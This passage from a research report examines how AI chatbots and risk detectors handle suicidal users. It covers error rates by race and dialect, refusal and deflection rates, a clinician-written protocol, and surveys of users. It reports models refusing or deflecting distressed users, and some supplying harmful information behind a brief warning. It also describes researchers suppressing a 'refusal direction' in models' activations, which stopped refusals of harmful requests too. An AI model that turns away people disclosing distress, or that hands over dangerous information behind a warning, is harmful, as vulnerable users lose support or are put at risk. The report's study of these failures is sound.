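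The harm here comes more from missed crises than from false alarms. Coley and colleagues suggest that patients in the groups the model misses have less access to mental health care and receive fewer diagnoses, so their records contain less for a model to learn from. Officials may also record some of their suicides as accidents. A health system could lower the threshold for flagging people in these groups, but NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* points out that this could expose those at low risk to unnecessary and intrusive interventions.

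Other models have performed more evenly across racial and ethnic groups. The two that Coley and colleagues tested were not in clinical use. An audit of the model that Kaiser Permanente did use in Washington state, which predicts suicide attempts, found no racial or ethnic disparities. According to Healio (2023), Papini and colleagues studied another model for predicting attempts, using data from 1.4 million visits in northern California. Its area under the curve was 0.85 and varied little between racial and ethnic groups. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks*, a study of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who had received opioids, found comparable false positive and false negative rates for Black and White patients.

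One possible reason is that attempts are much more common than deaths, so a model has more cases to learn from in small groups. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* reports a 90-day rate after a mental health visit of 0.65% for attempts and 0.023% for deaths. Even for attempts, samples can be too small to show whether a model is fair. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, sensitivity for Black patients was sometimes zero, but the data included just one Black patient who had attempted suicide for one of the two outcomes and twelve for the other.

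American Indian patients are poorly represented in the samples reported for some suicide risk models. In the study by Papini and colleagues, suicide attempts followed 19.3 of every 1,000 visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the highest rate of any group. Yet according to *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, the developers of one model reported no such patients in their validation sample, and in another model's sample they accounted for 1.1% of visits.

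By Bayes' theorem, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity in every group will still be wrong in a larger share of its flags where attempts are rarer. In the group with the lowest rate, attempts followed only 4.6 of every 1,000 visits. If a model had a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95% for everyone, about 14% of its flags would be right in the highest-rate group and about 4% in the lowest. A company that promises equal treatment therefore has to say which kind of equality it means.

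### Dialect and language

Hospital models rely mostly on diagnoses and prescriptions, but software that reads messages can also misread the way people write. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested how well software recognises emotion in tweets from Los Angeles written in African American Vernacular English and in General American English. Readers labelled 875 tweets by hand. For tweets with many features of African American Vernacular English, the study used only the judgments of African American readers who speak it.

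Among tweets that contained no anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly found it in 25% of those in General American and 60% of those in the dialect. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on dialect tweets as on General American ones. Swearing seems to be part of the reason. The software's labels, like those of readers who don't speak the dialect, depended more on swearing than the African American readers' labels did.

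The software also missed sadness more often in dialect tweets than in General American ones. SpanEmo's miss rate was about three times as high, and the other leading models' rates were 1.3 to 1.5 times as high. If a safety system made the same errors, a despairing Black user would be more likely to be misread as hostile and less likely to be offered help. On a platform that handles threats to others differently from self-harm, that user might even be put through the process for threats, which can end in a referral to the police.

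The study measured emotion, not suicide risk. Its tweets date from 2010 to 2014, only three African American readers took part, and some tweets had a single reader. But its results agree with older research on offensive language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, cites a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. People labelling these tweets were less likely to mistake them for offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect, so part of the bias came from the training labels. Suicide datasets also depend on human judgments, so they could have the same bias.

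There is less evidence about other languages. *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most systems depend on a model trained for one language and struggle with other populations. It proposes a method that works in Chinese and English, but its results don't show how often a chatbot wrongly flags Chinese speakers compared with English speakers. Neither OpenAI's prevalence post nor the Ash audit includes error rates by race, dialect or language.

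### Neurodivergent users and people with long-term suicidal thoughts

The same two sources give no error rates for neurodivergent people, such as those who are autistic or have ADHD. A detector trained on neurotypical people's writing might wrongly flag an autistic user who describes death in blunt, factual terms, or miss one who describes a crisis without any emotional words. Only measurement could show which error is more common.

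When people have had suicidal thoughts for years, a detector may correctly identify those thoughts but trigger the wrong response. If a woman mentions such thoughts in 200 conversations a year and is in acute danger during two of them, a detector that flags all 200 is right about suicidal ideation every time, but only 1% of its flags coincide with acute danger. She may learn to ignore the banner or stop mentioning the thoughts, and a reviewer who has dismissed her last 50 flags may also dismiss one raised when she is in acute danger.

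Ash's design allows for some mistaken flags. Stamatis and colleagues write that the banner may appear when a user refers to suicide in the past or without immediate danger, while the chatbot continues with an ordinary supportive reply. The conversation isn't interrupted, but the user can still see repeated banners. The researchers report their results by conversation, not by user, so the audit can't show whether a few people received most of the flags.

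## Do chatbots turn distressed users away, and why?

The main model's reply can turn a distressed user away whether or not a detector flags the message. Some replies openly refuse to discuss what the user has disclosed. Others deflect by offering only a helpline number or a disclaimer. Tests published in 2026 found frequent refusals and deflections in a few small or older models and very few in most of the others. The more typical failure is a reply that recognises the crisis and sounds kind but leaves out a step that a clinician would have wanted.

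### How often models refuse

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight language models about 3,200 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm: 1,504 from r/SuicideWatch, 1,500 from a general collection of posts about self-harm, and 243 from X. In the baseline condition, the prompt asked only for a kind, clear and helpful reply. Another model, GPT-5-nano, then sorted the replies without knowing which model had written them.

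The "any refusal" figure covers outright refusals, deflections, and generic replies that did not address anything specific in the post. Giving a helpline number counted against a model only if the model did so instead of engaging with the post.

Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused most often, at 20.9% to 28.4% of posts depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, refused 9.5% to 18.9%. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 3.3% to 7.0%, made up entirely of deflections and generic replies rather than outright refusals. The other five models, including Google's much newer Gemini-3.8-Flash, refused between 0.4% and 2.9%.

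GPT-4o-mini did worse when it had no instructions. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues sent users' messages to five models without added instructions, collected three replies to each, and had a language model grade them from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). GPT-4o-mini often answered a crisis disclosure with some version of "I can't provide the help you need" and general advice to see a professional. The grader typically gave these stock replies a 3. Middling scores made up 27% of the model's replies to suicidal ideation and 18% of its replies to self-harm, far more than for the other four models. Its average score fell from 4.96 on messages that involved no crisis to 3.67 on suicidal ideation.

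The grader was GPT-4o-mini, which might have favoured its own replies but gave them the lowest average of the five. The two studies used different messages and grading, but their contrasting results suggest that even one sentence asking for kindness may make GPT-4o-mini less likely to deflect.

Anthropic's own tests also found few refusals, though of a different kind of message. Its December 2025 post reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.075% of benign requests related to suicide and self-harm, or about 1 in 1,300. Haiku 4.5 and the older Opus 4.1 refused none. The company's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with each release) describe a similar pattern for newer models across sensitive topics in general. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, and low over-refusal for Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *System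 Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that this model also rarely over-refused.

Benign requests in the December test included questions on topics such as suicide prevention research. A low refusal rate on those requests shows that the word "suicide" alone does not make Claude refuse, but it is much weaker evidence of how Claude treats someone who writes that they want to die.

A chatbot can turn a distressed user away by sending a blank reply. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on simulated crisis conversations, and one of them returned a blank reply in 7.5% of cases. It did so in 34.2% of the conversations built around mounting agitation but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues take this as evidence of a safety filter that responds to the wrong signal.

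### Telling the model that the user is suicidal

Goel and colleagues tested whether telling the model what it is reading would reduce refusals. They ran every post under four conditions: the baseline, the post with labels describing it, the post with a protocol written by clinicians, and the post with both. For the Reddit posts, the labels came from a classifier that detects themes such as loneliness, hopeless self-hatred or the feeling of being a burden. For the other two collections, the label just recorded self-harm.

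They also assessed the quality of each reply, using GPT-5-nano to check for 29 possible faults in five groups: inattention, bias and stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement, and unwarranted certainty. They counted a reply as risky if it had at least one fault. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the share of replies to the Reddit posts that were risky, and the second is the share that refused in any way.

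| Model | Baseline | Labels only | Protocol only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% / 21.5% | 59.4% / 18.6% | 5.2% / 10.7% | 3.0% / 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% / 12.9% | 71.8% / 1.2% | 2.6% / 1.4% | 2.7% / 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% / 3.3% | 56.7% / 1.2% | 3.1% / 0.9% | 2.5% / 0.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 63.9% / 0.7% | 62.6% / 0.5% | 5.0% / 0.3% | 3.3% / 0.7% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 17.8% / 0.4% | 18.6% / 0.6% | 2.2% / 0.3% | 1.9% / 0.3% |

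MedGemma, a model built for medical use, almost never refused but had the highest share of risky replies at baseline, so a low refusal rate doesn't mean a model's replies are safe.

Labels made Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini far more likely to engage, but their replies got riskier. On the Reddit posts, labels raised risk significantly in four of the eight models and lowered it significantly in none. Results on the other two collections were mixed. MedGemma improved on both, while Gemma-3-27B, another Google model, got much worse on the posts from X. It overlooked the disclosure less often there, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. These inaccuracies included irrelevant or unreliable support services and unwarranted advice to escalate. Labeling a post as concerning self-harm apparently pushes a model towards offering help, and it may invent or misjudge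 the details.

The protocol worked much better. On its own, it significantly lowered risk in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three collections). The exceptions were gpt-oss-20b and Gemini-3.8-Flash, each on the posts from X. With labels added, risk fell significantly in all 24.

The protocol sorts posts into three levels and gives instructions for each:

- **Crisis.** The model says plainly that it is worried, acknowledges the person's distress in a sentence or two, and gives the emergency number and the 988 crisis line. It encourages them to contact someone they trust and asks whether they are safe now. It gives no general advice and stays under about 150 words.
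- **Elevated.** The model responds to what the person shared, asks directly about suicidal thoughts, mentions the crisis line and encourages contact with other people. It may add one simple coping step and a couple of practical suggestions.
- **Standard.** The model helps with what the person asked and does not raise suicide unless the post calls for it.

In the protocol-only condition, the model chose the level itself. Most of the improvement came without labels, which suggests that these models could usually recognise the danger but not identify the right response.

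The size of the improvement may be overstated because the same research group wrote the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so replies that followed the protocol were likely to suit the test. A reply of under 150 words with no advice also has few opportunities to be inaccurate or overconfident. But brevity can't fully explain the improvement, because replies at the elevated level, where the model may offer suggestions, improved about as much.

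The crisis instructions also come close to deflection, because they replace most of the conversation with referrals, softened by a sentence or two about what the person wrote. In the condition that combined labels and protocol, the Reddit posts were labeled as crisis level, although some people post on that forum because they are worried about a friend. A reply that treats them as suicidal would be a false alarm, and the 29-item check might not detect it.

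Anthropic has also relied on written instructions. It found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to Claude on the company's own website. Other companies building apps on these models would have to write their own instructions.

### Why a disclosure can set off a refusal

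Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a crime. Models may also refuse users who disclose distress because the disclosure triggers the same internal process as a harmful request, even though the user has asked for nothing dangerous. Goel and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside the models.

As a model reads a message, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded these for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, leaving out anything related to suicide or self-harm. They then subtracted one average from the other:

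refusal direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

In symbols, with H for the harmful requests, B for the harmless ones and h(x) for the activations at the end of request x:

d = (1 ÷ |H|) Σ h(x) over H − (1 ÷ |B|) Σ h(x) over B

Suppose each message's activations were two numbers instead of thousands. If harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2), the refusal direction would be the difference, (4, 0). Only the first number separates the two groups, so a new message with activations of (4, 3) would look much more like a harmful request than one with (1, 3). The researchers scored each suicidal disclosure by how far its activations lay along the refusal direction.

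The scores predicted which disclosures a model would refuse outright. Across the three collections, the area under the curve was between 0.88 and 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.73 and 0.90 for Phi-4-mini. Guessing would score 0.5. Since the direction was built without any examples about suicide, these models seem to handle some pleas for help much as they handle harmful requests. Goel and colleagues do not conclude that the models mistake one for the other.

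There is little evidence outside those two models because the others rarely refused. For gpt-oss-20b, scores predicted refusals or deflections well on the Reddit posts (0.83) but were no better than guessing on the general self-harm collection (0.49).

To test whether the direction causes refusals or only predicts them, the researchers suppressed it in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B and collected new replies. Each model's sample contained every post it had refused and an equal number it had answered. Phi-4-mini had therefore refused half of its Reddit sample the first time, but when asked again without suppression, it refused only about 35%. Whether a person gets a refusal seems to depend partly on chance, or on small differences in how the model runs.

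Suppressing the refusal direction cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of any refusal from 30–39% to at most 0.7%. Phi-4-mini almost stopped refusing outright, but it still deflected or gave generic replies in 9–18% of its samples. Suppressing a random direction had little effect on either model, which is good evidence that the refusal direction was partly responsible for the refusals.

The replies mostly got worse, though. On the Reddit samples, the share of risky replies rose from 44.7% to 71.4% for Phi-4-mini and from 48.2% to 71.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Risk rose in five of the six combinations of model and collection and stayed level in the sixth. Both models kept replying but became less likely to mention suicide or self-harm at all. Suppression also made them stop refusing most harmful requests, so it isn't a sensible fix.

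The protocol also reduced activity along the refusal direction, which raised the possibility that it worked simply by making refusal less likely. In Phi-4-mini, the researchers kept the protocol but restored this activity. Refusals on the Reddit sample rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies were risky, compared with 44.7% at baseline. The protocol's main benefit therefore came from what it told the model to write. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the activity did not bring refusals back, so the direction accounts for less of the protocol's effect there.

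These causal tests cover two small models, which the researchers chose because they refused often enough to study. Large commercial models may work differently, and outsiders generally can't examine their activations.

### Fewer invitations to go on talking

A chatbot can also become less welcoming without refusing anything. Judd, Vaz and colleagues studied this in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, using OLMo-2-32b, a model whose training data and code are public. In July 2025, 43 American mental health professionals and trainees each played several fictional clients. Each client disclosed one new risk factor per message for seven messages. The factors, which included hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and past self-harm, came from the review by Franklin and colleagues.

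The participants put each disclosure into their own words and judged each reply against five criteria, producing 829 judgments. OLMo nearly always expressed empathy and nearly always encouraged the client to seek support. It named a specific service in 41% of replies and invited the client to keep talking about the problem in only 14%.

That invitation became rarer as the conversation went on. When the seventh message disclosed past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance when the same disclosure came first. Yet OLMo also became more likely to acknowledge the risk the client had described.

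Judd and colleagues describe this as withdrawal and warn that it may feel like rejection to someone who has just opened up. It also goes against clinical guidance on suicide, which favours continued, direct discussion. But the experiment can't show that disclosures caused the pattern. Every message added another risk factor, so risk and conversation length increased together. OLMo might offer fewer invitations late in any long conversation. A comparison with ordinary conversations of the same length would show whether it does.

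The study also covered only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders for the seven risk factors. Only one person judged each reply, a therapist playing a part rather than someone in distress. The finding is best treated as something to look for in other models, not as an estimate of how often chatbots withdraw.

Other tests suggest that longer conversations are harder for models, but don't show why. In DistressBench, models met 74.2% of the clinicians' weighted requirements in conversations with one user message and 68.5% in those with several, nearly always three. The longer conversations may simply have been more demanding. Rein and colleagues tried to find where replies deteriorated, but gave up because their clinicians could hardly agree on how to rate individual turns.

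Anthropic also tested Claude on longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. The company counted both over-refusing and sharing too much as failures, so it's unclear from the figures which was more common. But a low refusal rate on single messages doesn't guarantee that a model will handle longer conversations well. Opus 4.1 refused none of the benign requests in the single-message test, yet it handled nearly half of the longer conversations badly.

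### Recognising the crisis and missing the next step

DistressBench gives the best evidence that under-response is now more common than refusal. It contains 718 conversations covering 23 kinds of suicide and self-harm crisis, and licensed clinicians or crisis counsellors wrote every user message. Each conversation has its own list of about ten requirements on average, weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the lists, then clinicians reworded nearly 90% of the model's items and added many of their own. Three language models graded the replies by majority vote, and they agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with one another.

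The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted requirements, and the median model met 71.4%. Models did best on requirements to avoid doing something and worst on requirements to act:

| Requirement | Median model | Best result by any model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Showing compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
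| Giving specific resources or safety steps | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation (helping to calm the crisis) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Adding a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row deserves little weight because the drafting instructions led the language model to put a disclaimer in every list, and clinicians may not have asked for one unprompted. A chatbot that helps a user without giving a disclaimer has not clearly failed them.

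To measure under-response more directly, Rein and colleagues took only the replies that met every requirement for recognising the crisis. There were 36,337 of these across all the models and repeated runs, and 12,824 of them missed at least one required resource or safety step:

12,824 ÷ 36,337 = 35.3%

The best model missed a step in 15.9% of the conversations it recognised and the worst in 69.6%.

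The 35.3% includes many conversations that did direct the user to help. The researchers examined 200 of these incomplete conversations and found that, in the final reply or earlier, 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. If the sample is typical, the 5.5% that offered no route represent about 2% of all recognised crises. In roughly another 4%, the user got one earlier in the conversation but not in the final reply. Most of the incomplete conversations fell short because the reply gave general advice where the clinician had wanted something specific.

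Models also add to the total when they fail to recognize distress. They met every recognition requirement in only about two-thirds of the runs where the measure applied. Some of the failures in the remaining third may be less serious, because the clinicians disagreed over whether a reply has to name the distress or can show understanding through its tone. The failure is clearer for Llama 4 Maverick, the lowest-scoring model. It met only 20.2% of the recognition requirements, so it often carried on as though nobody had disclosed a crisis.

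Models often seem to leave steps out because they prefer replies without them. The researchers showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, only one of which met a requirement the model had missed, and asked which was better to send. They then showed each model the requirement and asked which reply met it. Of the weight the models had lost, 85% came from requirements where they could tell which reply met the requirement but did not prefer it. When the missing item was a resource, the models argued in 39% of their explanations that leaving it out was right.

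A short reply may sometimes be appropriate. Longer replies scored higher on DistressBench because they had more room to satisfy items on its checklist. The winning model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. A crisis counsellor would probably not send 747 words to someone in acute danger, and the crisis protocol that Goel and colleagues tested allows about 150. Their test favours replies that say little, while DistressBench favours replies that cover everything, so neither can establish how long a good reply should be.

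DistressBench also covers a narrow range of users and behavior. Its conversations are simulated and in English, and its requirements are based on American crisis services. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so a simulated user could not get angry at a poor reply or leave.

### Indirect messages

Models refuse most often when people state their distress openly. When people only hint at it, models are more likely to do too little or to answer a dangerous question. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that all five models struggled when users asked for information related to self-harm or suicide without saying why. Some models gave neutral, factual answers to such questions, even though a model could label the same messages as signs of a crisis.

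The models differed widely in how often their replies received the lowest possible grade. Grok-4-fast, a 2025 model from xAI, received it for 17.5% of its replies to messages about self-harm and 6.4% of those about suicidal ideation. Llama-4-Scout received it for 4.8% of its self-harm replies, GPT-4o-mini for 2.9% and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 1.9%. GPT-5-nano did not exceed 1.2% in any category. Grok-4-fast in particular tended to open with a brief warning and then supply what the user asked for. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that this may be more misleading than a plain refusal, because the warning makes the reply look safe.

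These grades are somewhat uncertain. The model that assigned them came within one point of human experts 84% of the time, while two human experts came that close to each other 95% of the time. The models being graded also received each message without any earlier conversation, which makes hints harder to interpret.

Judd and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Moore and colleagues, which concluded that language models should not replace therapists because they tend to express stigma and respond inappropriately. Goel and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that a model can engage with a user and still overlook distress or affirm harmful beliefs.

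Because of the indirect messages, developers can't simply train models to refuse less. Models should refuse requests for dangerous information but not disclosures of distress, and one message may contain both. A good reply would withhold the information and still talk with the person, an approach OpenAI calls safe completion. A model that reacts to the topic alone will tend to refuse some people who only want to talk and answer others whose questions sound neutral.

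### Switching the user to another model

OpenAI announced a different remedy in September 2025. It would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models, even if the user had chosen another model. Later that month, GPT-4o users noticed that a different model was answering some of their emotional messages. Many objected that OpenAI was overriding a choice they had paid for, without telling them, and treating ordinary feelings as a danger. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would identify the model in use if asked.

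A rerouted user still gets a full reply, so rerouting is not a refusal and not necessarily a deflection. But some users were strongly attached to GPT-4o's manner, and a sudden change of voice just after someone has confided something could feel like a rebuff. A false positive could do this harm to a user who was merely sad.

The new replies may have been better. In the audit by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, GPT-5-nano averaged 4.94 out of 5 and GPT-4o-mini 4.55, and the newer model was more likely to offer specific crisis services and practical ways to cope. But both are small versions, and ChatGPT was switching between other models. Without a false positive rate from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell how many of the people it rerouted were in danger.

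### Which models fail in which way

Someone using one of the newer models in these tests is more likely to get a kind but incomplete reply than a refusal. A refusal is more likely in an app built on a small open model with no instructions about suicide. The studies used different messages and standards, so the table shows where each problem stood out, but not which problem is worst.

| Problem | Where it stood out | What the user had written |
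|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B | An open disclosure of suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Blank replies | One unnamed model in DistressBench | Messages showing mounting agitation |
| Deflection | GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4-mini | An open disclosure, especially with no instructions to the model |
| Fewer invitations to talk | OLMo-2-32b | A series of disclosures in one conversation |
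| Under-response after recognising a crisis | All 25 models in DistressBench, to very different degrees | A crisis that called for a specific resource or safety step |
| Harmful answers | Grok-4-fast, Llama-4-Scout | A request for information that hinted at a crisis |

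## Does deflection harm people who disclose suicidal thoughts?

Deflection leaves some people feeling rejected or ashamed, and a few have linked dismissive reactions from other people to later self-harm. Researchers don't yet know whether a chatbot that deflects makes suicidal behaviour more likely. The closest research consists of surveys and interviews with chatbot users, which can show how deflection feels but can't establish what it causes. Randomised trials could, but the relevant ones test whether asking people about suicide harms them, which is a less closely related question.

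### People whom chatbots have turned away

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the 53. Its definition of refusal includes replies that redirect the user to another topic, so many of the refusals it describes are deflections.

Participants read accounts of refusals and rated the psychological effect of each from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as the midpoint. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for effects within the same day and 4.07 for effects over days, weeks or longer. People seem to expect that a refusal will hurt at first and matter less later.

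These ratings are weak evidence of actual harm. Only 13 of the 32 users had met a refusal themselves, so most were judging somebody else's experience, and the accounts came mainly from complaints in the news and on Reddit. Users and professionals may not even disagree. Opinions varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 1.92 and 1.70. If each person counts once, the standard error of the difference between the groups, roughly the size of gap that chance alone could easily produce, is:

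√(1.92² ÷ 32 + 1.70² ÷ 21) ≈ 0.50

The actual gap was 0.43.

The interviews are more informative. When one man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could see one. A woman said the chatbot's first refusals made her feel ashamed, as if she had brought up something improper. Another man, who thought of ChatGPT as a friend, was angry and sad when it would not keep talking. He later decided it had been right to tell him to get help, but pointed out that he lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

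Only six of the interviewees were users, and some of the conversations they described had nothing to do with suicide. Their accounts show that deflection can hurt and that a person may later see it differently, but not how often it hurts or whether anyone was in more danger afterwards.

### People who used a chatbot in a crisis

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. Four of them had been actively suicidal at the time. The researchers also conducted 16 interviews with clinicians and advocates.

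After the conversation, 60% of respondents did something constructive: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep. One person called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" until they could phone their therapist in the morning.

Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had recommended one repeatedly. One respondent grew frustrated because "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to bed without calling.

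The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these people would have recovered or sought care without the chatbot. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit, and asked each person about their most memorable conversation. Nearly 80% were satisfied with that conversation. But the study could not include anyone who had died, and people who gave up on chatbots after a bad reply were less likely to answer.

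The helpline result is harder to dismiss, because the respondents' reasons for using a chatbot help explain it. About a third had nobody else available at the time, a third feared being judged, and a quarter did not want to burden anyone. As Tang and colleagues also point out, a referral sends these people back to the kind of help they have just avoided. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that many users are not yet ready to act on a referral and need help working out whom to contact and what to say.

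Even so, a helpline number that hardly anyone uses may be worth giving. If the sample were representative, zero callers out of 53 would be consistent with a true calling rate of up to about 5%. More than a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a rate of 1% would mean over 10,000 callers a week.

### Abrupt refusal secondary harm

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) coined the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for psychological harm that a chatbot causes by suddenly ending an emotional conversation for safety reasons. The harm is "secondary" because it comes from the safeguard, not from the original problem.

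In Ni and Yang's proposed mechanism, a user confides in a chatbot, gets warm replies and begins to feel safe. A safety rule then cuts the conversation off, often when the user most needs it to continue. The user feels abandoned or ashamed, and may become less willing to confide in an AI or a person again. Ni and Yang borrow this reasoning from attachment theory and from the ethics of psychotherapy, where a therapist who ends treatment without a transition is considered to have abandoned the patient.

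The evidence for this idea is a few users' reports, including a post on the social network RedNote by someone who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" until a safety warning interrupted. Ni and Yang present the idea as a hypothesis and call for research to test it. The interviews by Tang and colleagues support the early steps, since some users felt attached to a chatbot and hurt when it refused. The last step is much less certain, because one of those users came to agree with the refusal and another switched from ChatGPT to Gemini.

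The same reports also support another explanation. Tang and colleagues argue that a refusal hurts partly because the system has encouraged closeness for weeks without explaining its limits. If they are right, a gentler refusal would solve only part of the problem, and a chatbot that never posed as a friend might refer people elsewhere without hurting them.

Neither Tang and colleagues nor Ajmani and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that deflected or one that engaged, and Ni and Yang report no experiment. Their work therefore can't separate the effect of the reply from the effect of the distress that preceded it.

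### When people tell another person

There is much more research on people who tell a friend, parent or doctor about their suicidal thoughts. It is less direct evidence about chatbots, because a parent's anger differs from a chatbot's standard paragraph, but the researchers could ask people what they did next.

*Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 1,074 adults in five states who had ever had suicidal thoughts. About 76% had told someone. Other research puts the figure below half, and this survey's may be higher because it covered people's whole lives. Compared with White respondents, Black respondents had 0.28 times the odds of having told anyone, and Hispanic respondents had 0.66 times the odds.

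Those who had told someone rated how helpful it was, from 1 (extremely harmful) to 5 (extremely helpful):

| Who they told | Number of people | Average rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychologist | 132 | 4.31 |
| Psychiatrist | 143 | 3.99 |
| Doctor or general practitioner | 84 | 3.88 |
| Intimate partner | 325 | 3.83 |
| Friend | 277 | 3.78 |
| Suicide prevention hotline | 45 | 3.73 |
| Internet therapy program | 10 | 3.59 |
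| Parent | 171 | 3.52 |

Every average rating was on the helpful side of neutral, so telling someone usually went at least tolerably well. Ratings of parents had the lowest average and the widest spread. The survey can't show that psychologists respond better than parents, because different people chose to tell each. Among the 210 people who had told both a mental health professional and someone close to them, the difference in ratings was small enough to be due to chance.

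A first disclosure of suicidal thoughts is often incomplete. Kobrinsky and Ammerman (2026), in *Initial Suicide-Related Disclosure Characteristics, Motivations, and Outcomes Based on Sexual Orientation*, asked 259 American adults about the first time they had told anyone. About a quarter had held back something more serious than what they disclosed, such as a plan or an attempt. A listener who ends the conversation then may never hear the rest. Bisexual respondents were more likely than heterosexual ones to have made that first disclosure by phone, video or text (58% against 37%), so deflection online might affect them more.

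#### Reactions that feel dismissive

In *How Do Young Women Perceive Adult Responses*, Rheinberger, Mahony and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 Australian women aged 18 to 24 who had harmed themselves. More than half felt that an adult had dismissed their self-harm. Parents had ignored it, joked about it or become angry, and some professionals had offered coping strategies without first asking about the reasons for it.

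Some of the women said they had harmed themselves more severely or attempted suicide after being dismissed. One had gone to hospital, where staff told her they could offer no further treatment, and she attempted suicide later that week. She took this to mean that she was not ill enough to count. Another had phoned a crisis service that put her on hold and told her to go to an emergency department if it was urgent, which she had already tried.

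These last two cases resemble a chatbot's deflection more closely than an angry parent's reaction does. In both, a service the woman had turned to for help sent her away or referred her elsewhere.

*How do professionals and non-professionals respond to non-suicidal self-injury?* (Tan, Shahwan and colleagues, 2024) includes similar accounts from 20 psychiatric outpatients in Singapore. Half had met professionals who offered a solution before understanding the problem. Patients felt that rote replies meant nobody was taking them seriously, and some stopped wanting treatment. Half also described good experiences, typically with staff who stayed calm and listened. One patient described this as "Like finally someone can hear my story".

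In interviews like these, people explain their own behaviour, sometimes years later. They may be right about the cause, but someone whose condition was already worsening might have felt dismissed and harmed herself anyway. Both studies also recruited people who had harmed themselves, so they can't show how many others received a dismissive reply and came to no harm.

#### Whether people seek help again

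The evidence is mixed on whether dismissive reactions make people less willing to tell anyone else about their suicidal thoughts. Rheinberger and colleagues cite one study in which bad experiences made people more reluctant to disclose again and another that found no association.

They also cite research in which Ammerman and McCloskey distinguished two kinds of reaction, emotional support and practical aid. Emotional support meant listening, understanding and not judging. Practical aid included encouraging the person to see a counsellor or offering to help them get medical attention. People found both helpful, but only emotional support was associated with greater willingness to disclose again.

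A referral on its own is practical aid, so this finding counts against replies that contain nothing else. But Kobrinsky and Ammerman looked at whether people went on to seek help, and their result favours referral. People whose first listener had encouraged them to seek help had about 13 times the odds of doing so. The exact figure is doubtful because its published margin of error doesn't fit the usual method of calculation. Listeners may also have urged help most strongly on people who were visibly in danger or had already decided to get it, which could explain the association.

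The two results suggest that listening keeps people talking and that encouragement may get them to a doctor. Both are correlations, but they don't require a choice between the two approaches, since the same person can listen and encourage.

### Trials of asking about suicide

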